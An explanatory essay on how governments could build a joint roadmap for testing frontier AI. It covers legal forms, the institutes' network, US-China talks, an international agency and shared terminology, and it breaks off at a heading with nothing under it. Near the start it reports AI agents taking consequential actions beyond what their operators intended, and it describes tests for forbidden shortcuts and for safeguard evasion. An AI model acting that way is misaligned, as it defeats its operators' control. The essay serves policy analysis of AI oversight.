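# Intergovernmental roadmaps for AI safety evaluation and research: what they must specify and how to judge them

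## What an intergovernmental AI safety roadmap is

An intergovernmental AI safety roadmap is a document in which several governments agree what they will do together to test advanced AI systems and study how to make them safe. It sets out who will do each task, in what order and by when. Governments first took up AI safety as a group at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and they have issued joint statements on it every year since. The subject became more urgent in the summer of 2026. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testing institute had reported these incidents.

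As of early December 2026, no group of governments appears to have finished such a roadmap. Governments have a series of declarations, some shared technical guidance, and a network of state testing bodies that could carry out much of a roadmap if someone wrote one.

### What a roadmap contains

A roadmap has six elements: tasks, their order, an owner for each task, a date, resources and a check. A task is work that somebody can finish, such as "publish a common procedure for testing whether a model can find flaws in banking software". "Deepen cooperation on cyber risk" is an aspiration, because nobody could ever say it was complete. Order matters when one task needs the output of another, as when institutes must agree on a procedure before they can compare results. The owner is a named body, because when all signatories share a job, often none of them takes responsibility for it. Resources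 are staff, money, computing power and, for AI, access to models that private companies own. The check lets an outsider tell whether a task has been finished or only announced.

In 2020 the G20, a group of large economies, endorsed an intergovernmental roadmap for making cross-border payments cheaper and faster. It splits the work into 19 building blocks with milestones. A year later the G20 added numerical targets, including one that three-quarters of payments should reach the recipient within an hour by the end of 2027. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work, reports on progress every year, and in 2025 it warned that the world would probably miss the 2027 deadline. That is a poor result for payments, but the roadmap worked fairly well because it let everyone see the delay two years ahead.

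AI has a less encouraging precedent. TVC News reported that governments and companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to define the levels of risk that require an international response at the next summit, in Paris in 2025. The Paris summit ended without those definitions. The plan had a task and a date, but it seems to have lacked an owner who would have to explain missing the deadline.

### How it differs from a declaration, a treaty, a standard and a work plan

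A declaration records shared positions and intentions. A recent example is the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), whose first signatories were nine heads of state or government and nine companies. (The French presidency, which hosted the meeting, titled it the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026).) The signatories agreed, for instance, to create a public repository for test methods and results, but did not settle who would run it, when it would open or who would pay for it.

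A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it, but it doesn't have to schedule any work. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, obliges its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and leaves each to work out how.

Technical standards set requirements that an organisation can meet and an auditor can verify. ISO/IEC 42001, which the two main international standards bodies published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company can obtain a certificate under it, but the standard contains no plan for governments.

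An institute's work plan commits only the institute. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a February 2026 blog post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), ends with a very small work plan, under which the institute would lead the writing of detailed guidance on best practice "later this year". The task had an owner and a rough date, and the guidance appeared in July, but the plan didn't require any other government to do anything.

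These categories describe what a text does, so one text can fit two of them. A treaty or a declaration could have a roadmap as an annex. The framework for managing AI risk that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed in November 2026 could still become a roadmap, and would if its drafters added owners and dates. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that it is neither a treaty nor a regulation but a structure on which countries can build their own safety infrastructure, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

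### Frontier models, evaluations and the people who run them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the label soon passes to newer models. Narayan described current frontier models as increasingly able to act autonomously, use digital tools and complete long tasks with little human involvement once instructed. He cited tests, published by the AI Security Institute in May 2026, of how long a cyber task such models can be relied on to finish. Since late 2024 that length had been doubling every five months, and most of the newest models were well above the trend. At that rate, task length would grow about fivefold in one year and 28-fold in two. A government that signs a two-year plan for testing cyber skills should therefore expect those skills to be quite different by the end of the plan.

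An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers build a closed network, give the model tools and a target, and count how often it gets in. To find out what it tends to do, they might give it an ordinary job with a forbidden shortcut and watch whether it takes the shortcut. To find out what users can make it do, they try prompts meant to get past its safeguards. People use a whole system, which includes the model and the software, filters and tools around it. Government testers agree that they should evaluate systems too, but AISI lists how to do so as an open question.

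An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI and studies its risks. Several have dropped the word "safety" from their names, so the name alone is a poor guide. Britain's, founded in 2023, is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), and by November 2026 the press was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. France's INESIA is an institute for "evaluation and security", while Singapore and Canada have kept "safety". The institutes also differ greatly in size. The American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

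A third-party evaluator is a tester that is neither the model's developer nor controlled by the developer. It may be a non-profit, a university group, a private firm or a government institute. Like an outside auditor, it is useful because a developer that tests its own product has a financial stake in the result. But unless a law provides otherwise, the developer decides how much of an unreleased model the evaluator can see.

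### Why one country's tests are of limited use to another

Suppose an institute in one country reports that a model broke into a test network with a success rate of 20%, and an institute in another country reports 89% for the same model and network. Both figures can be correct if the first institute scored single tries and the second scored whether the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. If each try is independent and has a 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real tests also differ in their prompts, tools, time limits and scoring rules. A third government deciding whether hospitals may use the model cannot tell from the two percentages alone whether the institutes disagree.

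A low score is also ambiguous because models often do badly until the tester finds the right instructions and tools, a process called elicitation. A score of 20% may reflect a weak model or a tester who gave up early. The institutes' agreed guidance, introduced in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), therefore covers elicitation as well as model settings and scoring criteria. AISI argues that agreeing on such things across institutes makes evaluations easier to compare. Guterres made a similar case to a summit in Barbados in November 2026, asking for comparable assessments and common terminology, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported.

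Poorer countries have the most to gain from a roadmap because many of them will depend on tests that others run. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), the UN presented the Barbados summit as a way to narrow the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to handle them. In the related field of cybersecurity, Gill said, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

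Even with agreed methods, some results would not carry over from one setting to another. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, who sits on the UN's scientific panel on AI, said that models do markedly worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. Safeguards may fail in different places too, so even a flawlessly documented English-language test could be a bad guide to how a model behaves in Nairobi. And if ten institutes adopt the same procedure, all ten will miss whatever problems it fails to detect. I think this is a reason to agree on how to describe and report tests before agreeing to run identical ones.

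### The network of institutes

The body best placed to agree on methods is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES (the Network). It began as an ambition at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, where leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). In the last paragraph, they expressed their wish to develop an international network of key partners.

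The Network started six months later, in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, credits NIST's own AI institute with founding it. The ten members are the European Union and nine countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. Kenya was not a Seoul signatory. Germany and Italy were, but they have no seats of their own beside the EU's. China is not a member, which is a serious gap for a body meant to measure frontier AI.

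In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the NeurIPS machine learning conference, and took the new name. The United Kingdom became coordinator, a role it holds through 2026. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* attributed the change to a longer-term emphasis on rigorous and comparable measurement. Politics may also have played a part, since the United States had dropped the word "safety" from its own institute's name about six months earlier. NIST describes the US aim in the Network as technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Other members might not choose that wording, but they can still support good measurement even if they disagree about its purpose.

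The Network's output has since become more concrete. In February 2026 it published eight areas of consensus and five open questions. In July its members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance document, written mainly for third-party evaluators. The same month, the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each published a paper on one of the open questions. Members have also run joint testing exercises, and their next guidance will cover testing AI agents. All of this is advice that evaluators are free to ignore. The Paris signatories recognised that the Network could help make results comparable, but gave it no task or deadline. Only four of the Network's ten members (Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom) were among the first governments to sign in Paris.

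### The main documents, 2023 to 2026

- 1 November 2023: the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the EU, with the United States and China among them, jointly recognised the risks of frontier AI.
- 21 May 2024: the Seoul Statement of Intent, on cooperation in the science of AI safety.
- November 2024: the founding mission statement of the Network.
- 10–11 February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit statement, with 60 countries and organisations behind it but neither the United States nor the United Kingdom, according to ThePrint's *Sharpening divide over global governance of AI* (2025).
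- 13 February 2026: the Network's consensus areas and open questions.
- 19 February 2026: the text of the New Delhi AI Impact Summit, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), mainly on sharing the benefits of AI.
- July 2026: the Network's first guidance on best practice in evaluation.
- 21 September 2026: the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint initiative with Norway's prime minister.
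- 9 November 2026: the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security.

The number of signatories changes over time, so any count needs a date. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported that 22 leaders backed the Call for Control at its launch. Two months later, Gill counted 32 states and the European Commission. For the Paris text, BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* listed six countries and ten companies, while the Dutch government listed nine countries. Two weeks later, President Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Who was missing matters more than the count. The United States and China both signed at Bletchley, but neither was listed when the Call for Control was launched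 or when BetaKit reported on the Paris text. Google and Meta had not signed the Paris text by then either.

Since Paris, the UN and Barbados have held a summit, which closed on 23 November with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres wanted member states to develop a framework within a year. The UN's own news service, in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), reported a more modest call to begin discussions. Berliner Zeitung described the Bridgetown text as a political appeal without firm funding.

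A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI for the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), AISI will also publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The Compact is perhaps the most likely of the current proposals to become a roadmap, because it has a host, a technical institute and a target date of November 2027. However, the United States belongs to the G20, and President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

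In early December companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes. Those are pledges by developers, so they fall outside the list above. The next dates on the UN calendar are an informal plenary of the General Assembly on 15 December 2026 and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

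### The questions drafters have to settle

1. Which governments sign, and does the text bind them in law? A small group can agree on more, but it may leave out the countries where the developers are.
2. What do the key terms mean, and what measured level of capability makes an agreed action due? The Call for Control refers to capability thresholds without specifying any.
3. How should testers run an evaluation, down to the prompts, the tools, the number of tries and the scoring rule?
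4. How do institutes find out whether they get the same result from the same model, and when should one government accept another's result?
5. Which findings do they publish, which do they pass on in confidence, and how quickly do they report a serious incident?
6. Which research problems come first when there is not enough money or staff for all of them?
7. Who does each piece of work, who pays, and who controls the computing power and the access to models? Biometric Update sees a layered arrangement forming among the UN, standards bodies, national governments and independent evaluators, with the division of responsibilities still unsettled.
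8. When do the signatories revise the document, and can they change a test method without reopening the whole agreement?

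## Choosing the legal form and the signatories

Drafters must first decide how firmly a roadmap binds the governments that sign it. Governments can negotiate a treaty, make a political commitment and review one another's progress, or leave the work to their testing institutes. The choice affects who joins, because a government wary of international oversight may let its institute adopt a common test procedure but refuse to sign a treaty containing the same procedure.

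### Three legal forms

A treaty would make a roadmap legally binding, and treaties often come with a governing body and a permanent secretariat. According to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, an article on the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, negotiation and ratification also give the rules legitimacy. Uruguay relied heavily on the tobacco treaty to defend one of its measures before a tribunal. Governments can begin with a general treaty and add protocols on particular topics later. But negotiations may fail or produce something unworkable, and they cost a lot long before anyone benefits. They can also be followed by long delays. The parties to the tobacco treaty adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, and it took effect only in 2018. If a protocol on testing the cyber skills of AI models took six years, the models it described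 would no longer be in use.

Drafters can partly avoid this problem by keeping the treaty general. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that none of the binding agreements on biological weapons and pandemics mentions synthetic biology, but that lawyers generally read them as covering it because they treat international law as neutral between technologies. An AI treaty could require governments to have frontier models tested before release and leave the methods to a separate document that the institutes update. Belfield (2024) is among those who favour binding rules, and calls in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* for an international agency with powers of inspection.

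A political commitment is a public promise without legal force. It is stronger if each government must report its actions on a fixed schedule, as under the G20's payments roadmap. Guterres's proposed framework and Burnham's Manchester Compact would probably both be political commitments, and Guterres's envoy has said that his framework is not a treaty. Governments can agree on such a text in months and revise it without returning to their parliaments.

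A voluntary agreement may have no effect. The WHO has a voluntary code that asks rich countries to hold back from recruiting health workers whom poorer countries need. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports that, both eleven months and four years after the code's adoption, most informants surveyed in high-income countries saw no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result. To explain this, the researchers drew on three conditions that Hoffman and Røttingen had set out for global health treaties in 2015: compliance has to suit the participants' own interests, some institution has to encourage compliance or penalise non-compliance, and well-funded groups have to press for it. The WHO code has trouble meeting the first condition because it asks hospitals to turn away nurses they want to hire.

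The third form is technical cooperation, in which institutes agree on methods among themselves. The Network works this way, and the American government has been comfortable with it. The people who write the guidance also run the tests, and they can work quickly. The Network turned its list of agreed points into guidance in about five months. But an institute cannot commit its government to anything, and it cannot make a developer hand over a model unless national law gives it that power.

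Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) is the standard case for the weaker forms. They measure legal hardness by how binding a rule is, how precise it is, and how far governments delegate its interpretation and enforcement to someone else. Soft law is any arrangement weak on at least one of these dimensions. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it is harder to negotiate and limits national sovereignty more. Soft law suits governments that don't yet know what burdens an agreement will bring, because they can try it and adjust. Abbott and Snidal therefore consider soft law often the better choice in its own right, not only a step towards a treaty.

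That argument fits AI testing well, since nobody knows which tests will still be informative in two years. It also means that a roadmap can be both voluntary and precise. For evaluation, precision probably matters more than legal force. Under a binding duty to "test adequately", two institutes could still report 20% and 89% for the same model. A voluntary procedure that fixes the number of tries would prevent that discrepancy if both institutes used it.

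### What the record of treaties shows

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), is the broadest attempt to measure whether treaties work. It covers only treaties between more than two countries. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team spent ten years on it, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations. Their meta-analysis statistically combined the results of the 82 studies they judged to be of higher quality.

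These studies measured very different outcomes, such as tariffs and child labour, so the team put them on one scale by converting each result to a Z-statistic, normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error. However, a Z-statistic measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is, so a small effect in a big dataset can score higher than a big effect in a small one.

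Treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effects, according to Global Strategy Lab's *most existing international treaties do not work*, a summary from Hoffman's own research group. The group adds that some of these treaties may have been studied too little to detect a benefit. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design choice that seemed able to improve results in these fields. The successful treaties appear to have worked more through socialisation and norms than through long-term legal mechanisms, according to the summary of the findings in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*.

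An AI safety treaty would probably resemble a security or environmental treaty more than a trade deal, so these results are a reason to doubt that legal force alone would change what governments do. They are weaker evidence that adding enforcement would help. Governments choose which treaties to enforce, and they may do so mainly where they already intend to comply, so enforcement could appear to cause compliance that would have happened anyway. The results also don't show that voluntary agreements work better, because the study did not cover them. The WHO's recruitment code suggests that voluntary agreements can fail just as badly.

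The findings apply least well to technical cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, distinguish coordination games from mixed-motive games. In a coordination game, each side does best by matching the other. Once two institutes agree to report their results in the same format, neither gains by secretly using a different one, so the agreement needs hardly any enforcement. Before agreeing, they may still quarrel over whose format to adopt, since the other institute will have to retrain its staff.

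In a mixed-motive game, each side wants the agreement to hold but gains by breaking it while the other complies. Suppose two governments agree that their companies will hold back any model that passes a certain threshold. Each would like the other's companies to wait while its own go ahead. A milder form of this temptation arises when an institute has to publish an embarrassing result about a national champion. In such cases a shared wish for good science won't be enough, and the evidence on enforcement is relevant.

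The kind of enforcement available depends on the task. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries can enforce trade rules through reciprocity because they have exchanged concessions. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, so they rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. In disarmament, independent inspection is very important because every state has an interest in every other state's compliance. Sharing test results could work somewhat like trade, since institutes can stop sending results to a member that sends none back, while a promise to withhold a dangerous model is closer to disarmament.

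### Depth and the number of members

Downs and colleagues measure the depth of an agreement by how far governments must change their behaviour to comply, compared with a world in which they had never signed it. A treaty that bans something nobody was going to do is shallow, however dramatic its wording. They argue that deeper agreements need more enforcement, and a simple calculation shows why. Let *b* be what a treaty is worth to a government in each period when everyone complies, and *g* the extra amount it gains by cheating for one period. If the others respond to cheating by suspending the treaty for *n* periods, cheating does not pay as long as

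g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ),

where δ is the weight that the government gives to the next period compared with the present one. With δ at 0.95, a suspension of two periods deters cheating that is worth up to 1.85 times the treaty's value per period. A permanent suspension deters cheating worth up to 19 times as much.

Downs and colleagues analyzed a fuller version in which two countries each start with tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The countries can sustain a 5% cut by threatening only two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%.

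They were arguing against what they call the managerial school, led by Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes. This school observes that states generally comply with their treaties and that enforcement has little to do with it. It attributes most failures to comply to ambiguous treaty text, a lack of capacity, or changes in social or economic conditions. It therefore considers sanctions a poor remedy, and Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions look illegitimate because only major powers can impose them unilaterally. The school instead favors clearer dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and transparency, since a government that expects to be found out has less to gain from cheating.

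Downs and colleagues accept the observation about compliance but not the conclusion. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds that orchestras that rehearse a lot play as many as those that rehearse little, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras that rehearse little may have switched to easier pieces. States, too, choose treaties they can keep. According to Downs and colleagues, even the cuts under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, often cited as a success, mostly came before its ratification.

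The managerial school often cites oil pollution from tankers, a case that partly supports both sides. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and ships discharged from three to more than thirty times the limit. In 1978 the regime switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, and compliance became almost perfect although the tanks were expensive. An inspector can see whether a ship has the right tanks, which supports the managerial school's case for transparency. But ports could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. An AI roadmap could likewise combine easily checked requirements with penalties. It is much easier to check whether an outside evaluator had access to a model for thirty days before release than whether the developer took "reasonable care", and a government that found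 no such access could keep the model out of public contracts.

The need for enforcement may create a trade-off between depth and participation. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime might admit only states that will seldom need to break its rules. It would lose the benefit of including the rest, but its members could set and enforce a higher standard. This might explain why many deeply cooperative regimes are small while large ones tend to be shallow. They also warn about consensus, citing a plan to protect the Mediterranean whose members reached agreement by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping. Pollution then grew. Still, they treat the trade-off as a hypothesis, answering "We do not know" to the question of whether states must sometimes choose between a strong agreement and a broad one.

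A small club works less well for AI safety than for trade. Countries that cut tariffs among themselves benefit even if others stay out, but countries that test their own models carefully are still exposed to models released elsewhere. A club without the main developers' home countries would therefore leave much of the risk unaddressed. Its members could still use their buying power, for example by refusing to buy untested models, but this works only if their combined market is large enough to influence developers.

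### The United States, China and the available forums

The United States and China have both stayed outside the Call for Control and the Paris Declaration. The depth of the commitments doesn't explain this very well, because neither text requires much. The American objection seems to be to international oversight itself. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports President Trump as saying that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". ("SI", for super intelligence, is his administration's preferred name for AI.) Yet the United States remains a member of the Network, where it can influence how others test American models without accepting any duty to change those models. Drafters who want the United States to take part should therefore put as much as possible into technical documents and keep those documents separate from any political text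 it won't sign.

At home the administration has chosen a voluntary arrangement with companies. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology firms signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each firm. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An intergovernmental roadmap could build on the accord, since auditors need test procedures, but no other government is a party to it and nobody can enforce it in court.

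China isn't in the Network, so it communicates with the American government about AI mainly through bilateral contacts. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington, they added a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue was to meet by November. The White House gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Beijing told reporters that it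 "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but continued to say "artificial intelligence".

In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that the US and Chinese governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the remark, and UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI* gives the same account. This is the most relevant news for a roadmap on evaluation. If the exchange happens, it may be the first regular contact between the two governments on how to test frontier models.

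It is unclear whether the dialogue has started, because the reports cited here describe a meeting of the presidents and mention no separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump announced the next day that the two would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing. Bessent said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions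 should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA pointed out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 in Miami in December.

The incident channel is still a sensible place to begin, because both governments want a warning to get through, which makes it close to a coordination game. The American–Soviet hotline agreement took effect on 20 June 1963, the day it was signed. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which imposed much heavier obligations, took 20 months after signature to enter into force. But Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its own companies to report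 serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that existing AI safety institutes could supply the technical staff.

According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship will allow. China has reasons both to cooperate and to hold back. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* argues that Beijing has a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication, but also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead of its rivals.

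Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said after the September summit that the UN should have the central role in wider AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely seat, alongside a Chinese action plan on global AI governance. Both ideas appeal to countries that have no place in the Network. But an American government that rejects "globalist regulation" is unlikely to send its testers to an organisation in Shanghai, and it can block much at the UN. For now, drafters can reach the Americans through the Network and the Chinese through the UN. The bilateral dialogue is the most promising way to reach both on the details of testing.

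### The case for an international agency

Some people want a permanent organisation modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would promote research, spread the benefits of AI, and monitor whether countries regulate frontier models properly. A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would enforce the first by barring countries from importing the most advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. In Downs and colleagues' terms, this is a deep agreement with a heavy penalty, which is consistent with their argument.

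Belfield thinks the nuclear model suits AI because training a frontier model takes huge data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can find. The AI chip supply chain is even more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. An agency would also help countries that cannot afford an institute, and a staff drawn from many nations might be able to check American and Chinese models without either government having to trust the other's testers.

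The most serious objection is that the rules would be hard to enforce against the countries that matter most. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish anyone, and the United States and China can each veto any action by the Council. The chip agreement is meant to avoid this problem, but it depends on countries needing imported chips. Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips available to it while it tried to build its own, The Straits Times reported. He also thought Chinese chips were probably many years behind, so the threat of withholding chips still has some force, but it is likely to weaken with time.

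Inspection may also become harder. Belfield assumes that AI progress will keep coming largely from more computing power, and he accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms made large data centres unnecessary or if developers could spread training over many sites. Uranium enrichment leaves physical traces, but someone can copy a trained model onto a few drives. Belfield also expects such institutions to take years or decades to establish, while the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every five months.

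His own five-phase sequence could let governments proceed without settling the argument. It starts with institutes running the first frontier evaluations and strengthening the Network. Governments then develop safeguards at their summits, and compliance monitoring and trial inspections of data centres come only in the last two phases. A roadmap could schedule the early phases now, as technical cooperation, and set a date for governments to decide on the later ones. By then they would have several years of shared test results, and a treaty could adopt methods that the institutes had already tried.

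## Agreeing on terms, risk categories and thresholds

Once governments have chosen a legal form, they need to agree on how to define their terms. Suppose two governments promise to tell each other about every serious AI incident. If one counts any model that breaks out of its test environment and the other counts only cases that harmed somebody, the second can keep its promise without reporting most of what the first wanted to know. The same problem affects risk categories and capability thresholds, which are the levels of measured capability at which an agreed action is required.

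### The EU-US roadmap of 2022

The closest precedent is the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022). The two sides set up the council at a summit in Brussels in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*. The roadmap has three workstreams. In the first, on shared terms, experts were to define words such as "risk", "harm" and "risk threshold". The second, on standards and tools, was to produce a public online collection of metrics and methods for measuring whether AI is trustworthy. The third, on monitoring risks, was to produce a tracker of existing and emerging risks, along with tests that both sides could use.

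The drafters put vocabulary first because they expected shared terms to make measurements comparable and planned to use those terms when deciding which metrics to admit to the collection.

The roadmap had tasks, a rough order and an expert group for each workstream, but no dates and no budget. It divided its objectives only into short-term and long-term, and its main check was a plan to review progress and update the text "if needed". The council would not write standards itself, according to the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *Stakeholder Event on the EU-U.S. TTC Joint Roadmap for Trustworthy AI* (2023). Jeanmaire's *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (2023) argued early on that the council's non-binding nature limited its impact. I think the missing dates mattered at least as much, because without them nobody could tell whether the work was late.

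The experts published their first list, of 65 terms, in May 2023 as the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*. Where they could, they set a European definition beside an American one, then chose between them or combined them. For "safety", the European column described reducing the risk of accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour. The experts chose the American column's wording, taken from the standards body ISO, under which a system should not, in defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. This wording can cover a terrorist who uses a model to make a pathogen. The European definition leaves that case out because the harm is not an accident.

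Other entries would need more work before testers could use them. The list defines an evaluation as a "systematic determination of the extent to which an entity meets its specified criteria". Under that definition, an institute that explores what a new model can do without specified criteria isn't evaluating it.

The experts left another 41 terms pending because legislators or other institutions on either side were still working on them. These included "artificial intelligence", "risk", "harm", "misuse", "incident" and "developer". "Risk threshold", which the roadmap had singled out, is among neither the defined terms nor the pending ones.

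*The consumer perspective on the joint EU-US roadmap on AI* (2023) objected that definitions agreed in the council could pre-empt the EU's AI Act and American legislation. Too narrow a definition of "bias", for instance, might miss kinds of discrimination that the EU addresses. This concern about democratic control is fair, but it led to a glossary that defines "chatbot" and not "harm". Drafters of a new roadmap could avoid the dilemma with working definitions "for the purposes of this roadmap", so that institutes know what to count and lawmakers remain free to define the terms differently.

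The council invited comments in the autumn of 2023 and received 34. In April 2024 it published a second edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, with 13 new terms and 24 amended ones. Nobody had commented on 24 of the original 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus, although it could also mean that few people read the whole list. Four of the new terms had been on the pending list: AI system, life cycle, training data and deep fake. The experts took "deep fake" from the AI Act, which the European Parliament had just passed. The second edition still had no entries for risk, harm, misuse or incident.

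The council met in Leuven, Belgium, that same month. The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) announced the new list and a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the American AI institute. It still referred to "making progress" with the roadmap, and its passage on AI mentions no finished collection, tracker or joint test. The Leuven meeting was the last ministerial meeting before the American election, according to the Congressional Research Service. By March 2025 the next one was overdue. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, described a scenario in which the new administration would ignore the council without abolishing it.

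The roadmap could lapse in this way because it had no end date and no one outside the council was responsible for it. A replacement on the same scale looks unlikely for now, since the Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* calls a grand transatlantic agreement on AI currently unfeasible. But the United States and the EU both still belong to the Network, whose members could work on the unfinished terms without such an agreement.

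### Where the risk categories fail to match

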